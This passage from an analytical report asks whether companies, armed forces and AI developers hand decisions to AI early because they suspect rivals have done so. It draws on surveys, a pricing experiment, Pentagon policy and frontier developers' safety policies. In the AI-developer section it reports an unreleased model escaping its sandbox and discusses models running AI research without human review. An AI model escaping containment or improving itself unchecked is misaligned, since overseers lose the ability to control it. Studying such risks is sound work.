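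This is only an illustration, and the real multiplier could be very different. The 95% confidence interval around 0.704 runs from about 0.31 to 1.10. With a slope of 0.31, the original 10 firms would become 14 or 15. With a slope of 1.10, adoption would spread to every firm, as in the first chain.

The calculation also treats two different measures as the same, because firms gave their expectations about competitors' use of AI *or* robots, while the 0.704 describes their own plans for robots alone. The euro-area figure of 0.57 is even less suitable, because it relates the share of competitors that invest in AI to the share of a firm's budget that goes to AI. Putting it into the same formula would give a meaningless multiplier of 2.3.

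Firms would also have to notice each other's decisions, and they mostly don't. Even when firms were given the true figure in the Bank of Italy's survey, they gave it only about a quarter of the weight in their new estimate and gave their original guess the rest. The earlier slope of 0.24 already accounts for this, since it measures how plans respond to the news itself. With that slope, the multiplier is only 1.3 even if every firm receives the news. For AI, the Italian slopes are 0.02 and 0.07, so almost no firms would follow.

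Finally, a plan can fall through if money runs out or managers change their minds. Cullen registered a plan to test whether the firms followed through, using a second survey about a year after the first and administrative records on employment.

### From using AI to letting it decide

A company that buys AI because of its competitors might later delegate decisions to it. Once software prepares every loan, removing the officer who approves them may require little more than a change of settings. By then, the company may also have cut the staff who could have checked the loans. News about rivals mainly affected firms that already used AI, so it may be encouraging the firms closest to delegating.

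Most companies still seem far from handing decisions to AI. The ECB reports that around 70% of euro-area firms use AI, but only 7% describe their use as significant, and even significant use doesn't necessarily involve delegation. When Baumann and colleagues asked firms for their main reasons for using AI, 12% chose lower staff costs and 28% chose improving their core processes. Firms that wanted to remove people from decisions would presumably have chosen staff costs more often, although some might delegate to gain speed instead.

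Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm*, studied delegation in a laboratory. They divided 300 participants into three groups of 100 and paired them as rival sellers. In every round, each seller chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper seller if its price was 4 or less. If the prices were equal, the sellers split the customers. Participants played five games, each with many rounds and a new rival.

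One group always set its own prices. In a second, players could hand all their pricing to an algorithm at the start of each game and couldn't take it back until the game ended. In the third, the algorithm only recommended prices, and players could override it.

The algorithm had learned on its own to keep prices high. It started at 4, the price that gave the two sellers the highest combined profit. If the rival charged less, the algorithm dropped its price to 1 until both sellers had charged 1 in the same round, then returned to 4. Participants practised against it beforehand and saw how it had performed in an earlier experiment.

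Across the five games, players chose to delegate 53% of the time when delegation was binding, but accepted the algorithm's help 82% of the time when they could override it. So they were much more willing to use AI than to give up control to it. Players who could override the algorithm often did. When it recommended a price of 1, they charged more between 32% and 43% of the time.

Players also chose binding delegation less often as they gained experience, with its use falling by about five points per game. This is puzzling because players who delegated earned more on average, whatever their rival did.

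| Average earnings per round | Rival delegated | Rival set prices |
|---|---|---|
| Player delegated | 120 | 57 |
| Player set prices | 95 | 50 |

On these averages, a player should delegate even if certain that the rival hasn't, so the tipping suspicion is zero. But delegating sometimes went worse than average. In about a third of the games between an algorithm and a person, the person repeatedly undercut the algorithm. They charged 3 and took every customer, then charged 1 so that the algorithm would return to 4, and then undercut it again. Someone who does this perfectly earns 105 a round, less than the 120 from charging 4, but the player who delegated earns only 15. Normann and colleagues think these people cared more about beating their rival than about earning as much as possible.

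A player who had delegated and been exploited this way had a good reason not to delegate again. Delegation was dangerous because a rival that had kept control could take advantage of a predictable machine. The military examples in this report involve the opposite fear, that a rival has delegated and become faster. Speed had no value in this game because both sellers set their prices at the same time. In a real market, a seller that changes its prices by hand once a day might be more afraid of an algorithm that can change prices every minute.

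The version with recommendations looks more like a stag hunt. Players earned 69 each if both used the algorithm, 70 each if neither did, and 61 each if only one did. A player who wanted to maximise average earnings should therefore have used the algorithm only if the rival was more than about 56% likely to use it. This threshold is rough, partly because few pairs in this group did without the algorithm.

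Normann and colleagues also asked players after each game how likely their rival was to have used the algorithm, and paid them for accuracy. When delegation was binding, players put the chance at 81% on average if the rival had delegated and 38% if not. When players could override the algorithm, the figures were 59% and 46%, so rivals who had delegated were much harder to tell apart from those who hadn't.

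These answers can't show whether suspicion leads to delegation. Players gave them after the game, about a rival they had just watched, and then moved on to someone else. To test whether it does, researchers would need to tell some players, before they chose, that their next rival had probably delegated, tell others the opposite, and compare how many in each group delegated. They would also need a game in which being slower than a rival puts a player at a disadvantage.

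### Where false impressions come from

Companies have reasons both to advertise their use of AI and to hide it. Cullen and colleagues point out that a firm may want to look innovative to customers and investors but also to keep its methods from competitors. Companies therefore often hear about technology informally, through people who sit on several boards or business owners who know each other. In a fast-growing field, even an accurate impression of what competitors are doing soon becomes outdated.

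The published figures a manager can find differ widely, as these examples from the papers by Cullen, Baumann and their colleagues show.

| Firms | Survey | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Italian firms with at least 10 employees | EU survey of computer use | 8% |
| Italian firms with at least 20 employees | Bank of Italy, early 2025 | 28% |
| Italian firms of all sizes | ECB and European Commission, late 2025 | 51% |
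| American firms | US Census Bureau | 18% |
| American, British, German and Australian firms | Survey by Yotzov and colleagues | 69% |

The surveys cover different firms at different times and count different things as use. Even if they are all accurate, a manager who reads that 69% of firms use AI could easily imagine that most competitors have automated important work, when many of those firms may only have tried a chatbot.

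Some companies have gone further and lied about their AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about how they used AI. The two firms paid $400,000 in total. Lawyers and regulators call this "AI washing".

Presto Automation sold a system that took spoken orders at drive-through restaurants and falsely claimed that it removed the need for people to take orders. In January 2025, the SEC found that the vast majority of orders had required human help. In April 2025, American authorities charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with deceiving investors. They alleged that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere had completed purchases that the company said its AI was making.

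A restaurant chain that believed Presto could have concluded that its competitors no longer needed people to take orders, and rushed to match an ability they didn't have. It would have been misled in the same way as the spectators who saw the same Soviet bombers fly past twice. But the SEC's case was about misleading investors, and it doesn't show that any chain responded this way. We also can't tell from a few enforcement cases how common such claims are.

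Firms should overestimate their rivals' AI use when rivals exaggerate it and underestimate it when rivals conceal it. Most of the firms in the Italian and euro-area surveys underestimated it, so concealment and inattention seem to have a larger effect than exaggeration, at least on beliefs about ordinary use. Beliefs about delegation could be different, because a company has little reason to announce that it is trying out a chatbot, while a claim to have replaced a whole department with AI is likely to attract attention whether or not it is true. No survey discussed here asked firms how many of their competitors let AI make decisions.

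Executives often say they are afraid of falling behind. In a survey of 2,000 chief executives that IBM published in 2025, 64% said this risk led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. This seems to fit the idea that companies act too early because of rivals, but IBM sells AI systems and consulting, and benefits if executives believe their competitors are hurrying. The question was also about investing in technology in general. Only 37% of the same executives agreed that it was better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow".

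Surveys like IBM's are weak evidence even when the sponsor has nothing to sell. Executives may not know why they made a decision, or may blame competition to justify an expensive project that has produced little. Those who report fear of competitors may have wanted the technology anyway. The information experiments avoid that problem by changing what firms believe, and they found a much smaller effect. Firms that learned their rivals were further ahead than they had thought moved less than two percentage points of their planned investment to AI.

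## Do armed forces loosen human control because they expect rivals to?

Most of the companies in the last section underestimated how much their competitors used AI. American defence officials have tended to assume that foreign rivals use it heavily, and some argue that the United States must give machines more authority because its enemies will. It's much harder to find an armed force that reduced human control for this reason. Fast missiles, jammed radio links and a shortage of forces explain most known cases of reduced control at least as well. Experiments suggest that a rival's weapons can change people's opinions, but this is weak evidence about what a commander would do.

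### A hypothesis about authoritarian states

When Robert Work asked in 2016 about competitors who let machines decide, he didn't say which countries he meant. He had been more specific in a December 2015 speech at CNAS, published as *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015). There he hypothesized that authoritarian regimes, which distrust their own people, will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions", and then asked, "Why do I know that?"

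His answer was the Soviet "reconnaissance strike complex", a plan to link sensors to precision weapons, which he said the Soviets had intended to be completely automated. He had quoted General Gerasimov's prediction of robotic units that could fight independently. He also said that American intelligence suggested adversaries were considering a move towards AI and autonomy on the battlefield.

One plan by one authoritarian state is thin evidence for a claim about authoritarian states in general, and any government that wants to hit moving targets quickly has a reason to automate. Gerasimov was also predicting what would soon be possible. The Soviet record on nuclear weapons is evidence against the claim, since the military apparently rejected a fully automatic version of Perimeter and kept officers in the bunker.

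The theory behind the hypothesis is also uncertain. An autocrat who worries that soldiers will disobey or join a coup may well prefer machines. But a few people would still have to write the software and hold the access codes, and the autocrat may trust them even less than the generals.

The evidence about Russian intentions is somewhat better. According to a paper by CNA, an American military research organisation, Russia's defence ministry expected AI to eventually let a command system called ACS find targets and "distribute missile strikes without human intervention" (quoted in Defense One, 2021). The Russian military began testing ACS concepts in 2019. This shows that officials wanted to delegate in the future, but not that they had done so or that they distrusted their soldiers.

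Work thought the United States' advantage was its people, who had grown up in a democracy and would use technology with more initiative, and he didn't conclude that the country should copy a fully automated enemy. In another talk, covered in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Democracy's Tactical Advantage*, he said the Pentagon expected battle networks to break down in war and relied on its people to keep operating. If he was right, a rival that automated everything would have made a mistake.

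Work's reaction to another suspected programme was similar. He told the CNAS audience that adversaries were pursuing "enhanced human operations", rather than just assisting soldiers with wearable electronics, and that this "scares the crap out of us". Despite this fear, he said only that the United States would have a big decision to make about whether it was comfortable doing the same.

Eight months later, Brecher and colleagues quoted Work's hypothesis as evidence that America's adversaries worry less about autonomous weapons. They then called for a change in Pentagon policy, which Work hadn't recommended, so that the United States could fully develop these weapons. Their essay opens with a warning that American soldiers might meet battalions of autonomous Russian robots in 2018, but no such battalions appeared.

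*Letting Go of the Loop* (Heins, 2018), an Air Force major's student paper for the Naval War College, makes the argument even more bluntly. Heins wrote that if an enemy automated killing to make decisions faster, the United States "would have no choice" but to do the same or risk losing. His examples of Chinese technology include a light show of 1,108 drones and a laser robot that supposedly kills mosquitoes, though he admitted finding no proof beyond promotional material that the robot worked. The drones were real and could be useful in war, but we can't infer from a light show whether a Chinese commander would let them choose whom to attack.

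### How the Pentagon weighs speed against reliability

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. He told senior leaders that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth didn't define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

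Hegseth was effectively claiming that the Pentagon is above its tipping suspicion. In the earlier example of the lender or navy, that threshold depended heavily on how much harm a failure would do and how much more testing would help. He didn't estimate either of these or say how likely rivals were to get ahead.

He also applied the same judgement to very different uses of AI. The strategy covers both chatbots for three million staff and AI agents for "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The Pentagon might learn a lot by waiting another year before it let software decide what to bomb, but it would learn little by waiting that long to let a chatbot draft memos that someone will read anyway.

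Hegseth described military AI as a race, but he named no rival country and didn't claim that any rival had reduced human control. He said the United States was ahead and had to build on its lead, and he attributed the race to the accelerating pace of American commercial innovation. One of his targets is to give the armed forces the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. That timetable depends on when American companies release models, so it would be the same if China did nothing.

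The 30-day target could make it harder to know when delegation is safe. Tests of one model don't necessarily apply to its successor, so a force that keeps changing models may never gather much evidence about any of them. Hegseth also listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to speed. He created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

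Officials will rank many of the Pentagon's AI projects by speed and impact, and exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI may lose funding. An officer could therefore hurry to adopt AI to keep up with another American unit, without thinking about China. This resembles the reputational herding described earlier, with officers trying to impress the Pentagon's leaders.

According to The Decoder, the navy's 2026 strategy repeats the judgement that moving slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. The foreword to the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* tells leaders to "dismantle barriers" to AI. Daily users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI, rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. The Decoder reported that they used it for work ranging from office tasks to combat operations. These figures show that the armed forces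 adopted AI very quickly, but they do not show how many decisions the forces delegated to it.

President Donald Trump made a more direct claim about rivals in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. He wrote that competitors were using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", but gave no examples. The claim may be true and rest on classified intelligence, but outsiders can't check it without public evidence.

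Trump also ordered the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information about foreign AI, including how other countries use and govern it. This could eventually test the claim. But he gave the Pentagon only 90 days to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons, and didn't make the rewrite depend on what the intelligence agencies found.

In the memorandum, Trump required AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. The memorandum therefore wasn't simply an order to remove people from decisions. He also blamed earlier administrations for slowing adoption through bureaucracy and for depending on single suppliers, so suspicion of rivals was only one of his stated reasons for going faster.

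### What Chinese military writers say

Chinese military writers have watched American programmes closely. In *Battlefield Singularity* (CNAS, 2017), which draws on many Chinese-language sources, Elsa Kania found that American initiatives, including the strategy that Work led, had influenced early Chinese military thinking about AI. Some Chinese writers expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, when combat would become too fast for human minds to keep up.

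Like Work, the writers who made this prediction were worried about speed, and their worry didn't depend on believing that the United States had already delegated anything. An American planner could still read their articles as a sign that China intends to remove people from decisions, just as a Chinese planner could read Hegseth's strategy as a sign that the United States does. Each country's writing about what its rival might do could then become evidence for the rival's suspicion.

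Chinese experts also have doubts about military AI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The experts who wrote them described several technical problems that could prevent China from using military AI well, and questioned whether the systems were trustworthy. Their concerns don't fit well with the idea that China will automate regardless of reliability, but what Chinese academics publish may differ from what commanders do.

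### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon first issued its rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised version defines these weapons as systems that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). It also includes a flow chart for working out whether a weapon needs approval from senior officials (Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09*, 2023).

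The US directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve every lethal shot. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who was then a Pentagon official, said that it does not prohibit any type of weapon, according to Task & Purpose's *In first update in a decade, the Pentagon plans for AI's increased*. It requires designers to make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can use "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing where and when to release a weapon, and leave the choice of targets to the machine.

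American forces could therefore delegate much more without any change to the rule. Rivals have little way of knowing whether American forces have done so, because the Pentagon wouldn't tell DefenseScoop how it was carrying out its reviews. A foreign analyst who sees a permissive rule and no record of how officials apply it could easily suspect that they already delegate much more.

The public explanation for the 2023 revision didn't mention rivals delegating to AI. In the Department of Defense announcement, Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, pointed to dramatic advances in technology and said the update would help keep the United States a leader in safety as well as in new systems. The revision also kept the 2012 wording about human judgement almost unchanged. It is therefore poor evidence that suspicion of rivals had loosened the rule.

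Trump's memorandum of June 2026 is better evidence, because in it he complained about competitors' lack of oversight. It required a new version of the directive by early September and yearly reviews after that. Officials could comply without weakening human control, and Trump asked them to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. Nguyen and Horowitz wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the memorandum makes the chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI.

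Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former marine, wrote to Hegseth a week later about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He was concerned that the Pentagon might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he asked whether the group developing autonomous weapons had staff dedicated to preventing harm to civilians.

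The Pentagon had already taken coercive action against Anthropic, an American AI developer, in February and March 2026, after the company refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the action unprecedented. The Pentagon may have wanted to delegate more to AI, but it may also have objected to a supplier deciding what the armed forces could do. Trump's memorandum at least partly supports the second explanation, since it directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or change AI systems on which the armed forces depend.

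### What else could explain military autonomy

One test is to imagine that the enemy had the same weapons but kept people in control of them. If the pressure to automate would remain, the enemy's delegation isn't its cause.

| Case | Main pressure to automate | If the enemy kept people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Missiles arrive too fast for people | Pressure remains |
| Drones that steer themselves to a target | Jamming cuts the pilot's link | Pressure remains |
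| Large American drone programmes | China has more ships, missiles and people | Pressure remains |
| AI-assisted targeting in Gaza | Demand for many targets | Pressure remains |
| Cyber defence | Automated attacks are too fast for people | Pressure falls |

In his 2015 speech, Work gave Israel's Iron Dome as his example of a machine that has to act faster than people can. It calculates where incoming rockets will land and doesn't fire at those that will hit empty ground. It has to be fast because rockets arrive quickly, and their flight time is the same whether a person or a computer launched them.

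In cyber defence, by contrast, an attacker's delegation does create pressure for the defender to delegate. Atherton (2018) pointed out that defenders already used automated systems against automated attacks, which happen faster and on a larger scale than people can manage. This is probably the clearest example of a rival's delegation having this effect, but it isn't an example of suspicion, because defenders can see the attacks. The defender's delegation also isn't necessarily premature, since there might be good evidence that the automated system works.

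A drone that can finish its mission without a radio link is useful against jamming, even if people make all the enemy's decisions. Atherton called remotely piloted aircraft "an anomaly of open skies". They work well when no enemy aircraft can shoot them down and nobody interferes with their signals. Work had seen what happens otherwise in eastern Ukraine, where Russian forces jammed satellite navigation signals and Ukrainian drones fell out of the sky.

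In the full-scale war that began in 2022, Russia and Ukraine have both used drones that can follow a target by themselves in the last part of the flight, after a pilot has chosen it. Both have also flown drones on long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming can't affect. The cable keeps the pilot in control, so its popularity suggests that commanders often wanted a reliable link more than an independent machine. It also suggests that fear of the enemy's faster algorithms wasn't the main reason for autonomy, because a cable wouldn't have helped against them.

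A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't make clear whether any of the drones had chosen a target independently. Here too, the drones' ability to work without a link is a simpler explanation for their use than a belief about what the other side had automated.

**A shortage of forces.** In August 2023, Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. She said it would help overcome China's advantage in ships, missiles and people. One person can't pilot hundreds of drones by hand, so a force that wants to use many machines with few people has to automate some of the work. Bajak (2023) pointed out that possible consequence in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*. China was certainly the reason for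 Replicator, but Hicks was worried about the size of China's forces, not how much China had delegated to machines.

Hegseth gave a similar reason for the Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced in September 2026. He said Ukraine had shown the need for a system that could adapt quickly (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*). The Pentagon wants to establish the command by October 2027. Two months after the announcement, the project preparing for the command issued a memo with near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is supposed to speed up the use of robots across the armed forces, but despite its name, it could do so while people still chose every target.

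The magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its systems only helped analysts. If the officers were right, the army sometimes did almost no human review, even though its enemy had no comparable system. The officers said the pressure to find more targets came from their own commanders.

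Other armed forces may face the same problem. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI could select military targets faster than people could check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This can happen without anyone deciding to remove human control, if commanders ask for more targets without adding people to check them.

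Rivalry can still matter in these cases. A military that expects to fight a strong opponent will want more drones and faster missiles, which give it a reason to automate. But here an ordinary arms race leads to delegation. If a military delegates because of the number or speed of the enemy's weapons, proof that the enemy still uses human operators won't reassure it.

### Experiments and wargames

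Experiments can separate causes that occur together in real wars. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Horowitz reported two experiments with members of the American public. Participants were significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they had reason to fear that other countries or non-state groups were doing so.

This is direct evidence that a rival's behaviour can affect what people will accept. But supporting the development of a weapon is a smaller step than letting it choose targets in a war, and the public doesn't bear a commander's responsibility. Mentioning an enemy's autonomous weapons may also make people imagine a more dangerous enemy in general. To rule this out, researchers would need a comparison group that was told the enemy had equally effective weapons under human control.

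Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer had 580 players make decisions in a wargame for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), to study how cyber weapons might affect a crisis between nuclear powers. Players who feared that a cyberattack could disable their nuclear command system didn't rush to use nuclear weapons. But the researchers concluded that such vulnerabilities could encourage players to give subordinates launch authority in advance or automate the response.

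Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders had a similar purpose. In both cases, the worry was losing the ability to respond, and a rival could cause that worry even if it kept people in charge of its own weapons. The wargame therefore supports the idea that fear leads to delegation, but not the narrower idea that suspecting a rival of delegating does.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020), a RAND report, describes a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. This is what Scharre's "flash war" would look like on a small scale. A single game shows that such an outcome is plausible, but it can't show how likely it is or whether slower systems would have prevented it.

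The players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve and commitment, a motive that the earlier models leave out. An actor that delegates as a signal wants its rival to notice, while the actors in most of this report have reasons to hide what they have done. Signalling could be dangerous if the rival responds by delegating too, because neither side could then easily switch its systems back without looking weak.

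### Reasons to keep people in control

Commanders have reason to resist delegation because they are responsible for everything that happens under their command. Heins wanted them to give up some control but accepted that they were right to be wary. He expected many to balk at letting a machine decide to kill someone, so he suggested starting with defensive systems, which would be easier to accept politically and would help develop the technology for offensive ones.

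Armed forces can also be slow to copy a weapon that clearly works. Heins described an 1893 battle in southern Africa in which 300 colonial police with five machine guns defeated thousands of Matabele fighters. A newspaper at the time reported five British deaths and 2,000 among the Matabele. Heins wrote that European military leaders saw such results repeatedly but were still reluctant to change their ideas about war before 1914. He used the story to warn against waiting too long, but it is also evidence that commanders don't automatically adopt whatever a rival has.

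A rival's delegation may even be a reason to wait if the rival's system is unreliable. In the earlier example, an actor lost 12 if it waited while its rival delegated. Suppose the rival's system also has a 30% chance of failing, in which case the actor loses nothing by being second. The expected loss from being second falls to 8.4 (0.7 × 12), and the tipping suspicion rises from 42% to about 60%. Work's question rests on the assumption that fast machines might win even with bad decisions, which is more plausible for missile defence than for a system that might attack its own side's troops.

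An enemy can also exploit a system that isn't ready. Gallego warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths, and that the United States could then lose access to bases in allied countries. In the pricing experiment described earlier, people similarly took advantage of a predictable algorithm.

Caution hasn't prevented American leaders from announcing that they will accept more risk for the sake of speed, and Trump mentioned rivals' lack of oversight when he ordered a new policy. But to show that suspicion had caused premature delegation, we would need a case in which commanders thought a system wasn't ready and handed decisions to it anyway because they believed an enemy had delegated. None of the strategies, programmes or wars described above provides one. Armed forces keep much of the relevant evidence secret, so such a case could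 exist without the public knowing.

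## Do AI developers hand over their own research because rivals might?

Unlike lenders and navies, AI developers can delegate the work of building better AI. Like armed forces, they keep most of the evidence about this delegation secret. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, have both acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. So rivals seem to affect how fast they go. There is much less evidence that either company lets AI run its research because it suspects the other of doing so.

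### Why research is different

Developers can use AI in research to very different degrees. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that AI companies have for years used models to make their chips' calculations more efficient and to write code that filters data. At the other extreme, which Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor, which would build its own, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it. A developer would be delegating well before that point if, for example, it let a model choose and run experiments that nobody reviewed.

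Being second could be especially damaging in AI research because a lead can grow. Suppose two developers are level, and one doubles its research speed by delegating. After six months, it is six months ahead. If its better models then raise its speed to three times the original, it is 18 months ahead after a year. A large loss from being second lowers the tipping suspicion. But the loss from a failure could grow too, since a flaw in one system might carry over into the systems it helps to build.

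Rivals see very little of this. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a single delay can be as long as the gap between them. A developer that compares only public models could easily be wrong about who is ahead.

Models can also act inside a company long before customers can use them. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause may protect the public, but it also leaves competitors knowing less about what models Anthropic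 has.

Even a rival that knew exactly how capable a developer's model was wouldn't know what the developer trusted it to do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Photographs from a U-2 could show that an airfield had no bombers, but not whether a researcher had read an AI's plan for an experiment before the experiment ran.

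### Clauses about careless rivals

Several developers have published policies on the safeguards they need before they train or release more capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) all covered AI's ability to do AI research and what to do if competitors were less careful. Companies revise these policies often, so later versions may differ.

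| Developer | What rivals would have to do | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Develop or release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" it |
| Anthropic | Pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or be about to | No standard given |
| Google DeepMind | Fail to adopt similar protocols | No standard given |

Suspicion alone wouldn't satisfy OpenAI's clause, although OpenAI itself would decide whether it had enough proof. It would also have to judge that relaxing its safeguards didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI could probably confirm that a rival had released a dangerous model, because anyone can test a public model, but it would struggle to confirm that a rival was letting an unreleased model run its research.

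Anthropic's clause required less, since a forecast that a rival was about to pass the threshold could be enough. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already created a serious danger, lowering its own safeguards would add little to it. That is true only if two unsafe systems aren't much more dangerous than one. Anthropic also said it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind said only that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

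In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of its policy and dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The company argued that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on. It still promised to delay development if it thought that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Suspicion matters more under this version than under the old one. A developer that believes a competitor has a stronger hidden model doesn't think it is leading, so its promise to delay no longer applies. The developer doesn't need to show that the competitor has been careless or even that the model exists.

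### What Anthropic did in November 2026

Anthropic nonetheless postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model. Amodei (2026) described the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed laws to slow AI development and listed steps the company was taking voluntarily. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the paragraph about the delay in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly so that Anthropic could protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it.

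The other step was a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, during which Anthropic won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes this commitment, which Amodei called an experiment. The wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Amodei also proposed an industry-wide legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

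Only the waiting period directly limits delegation. The training delay postpones the next model but doesn't stop Anthropic from giving more authority to the models it already has. The waiting period gives researchers two weeks to test a finished model before one use of it, but doesn't set how closely they must check the model's work afterwards.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are so close together and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He was describing how advanced rivals' models are, not how much research those rivals leave to AI. He also wrote that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, and that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued that holding back entirely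 would leave AI to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast was reckless.

The fear of authoritarian states may be based on a wrong guess about China's intentions. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They note that a US congressional commission still recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024. The original Manhattan Project began with a mistaken fear of a rival. But China may catch up without trying to win a race, so Amodei's concern about the size of the lead doesn't depend entirely on what China intends.

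RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone, arguing that if Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it moves quickly but only 60% if someone else does, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. This argument is close to Tan's "saviour premium", described earlier, and it assumes that somebody else would definitely carry on. Suppose the chance of a good outcome would be 95% if everyone stopped. Stopping would then be better if the chance of a rival carrying on were below about 43% (15/35).

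### How much time the steps gain

The day after Amodei's essay, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect of the two steps. It estimated that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can have better methods ready when training starts.

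The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026) made separate estimates with the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
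| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Even if all research stopped during each 14-day wait, six new generations of models would add only 84 days. Häggström, who uses six generations as an optimistic assumption, finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless.

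Both sets of estimates come from one model, so their agreement is weak support for either. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer slowdown. Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and useful practice, but thinks it would be best to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal with China.

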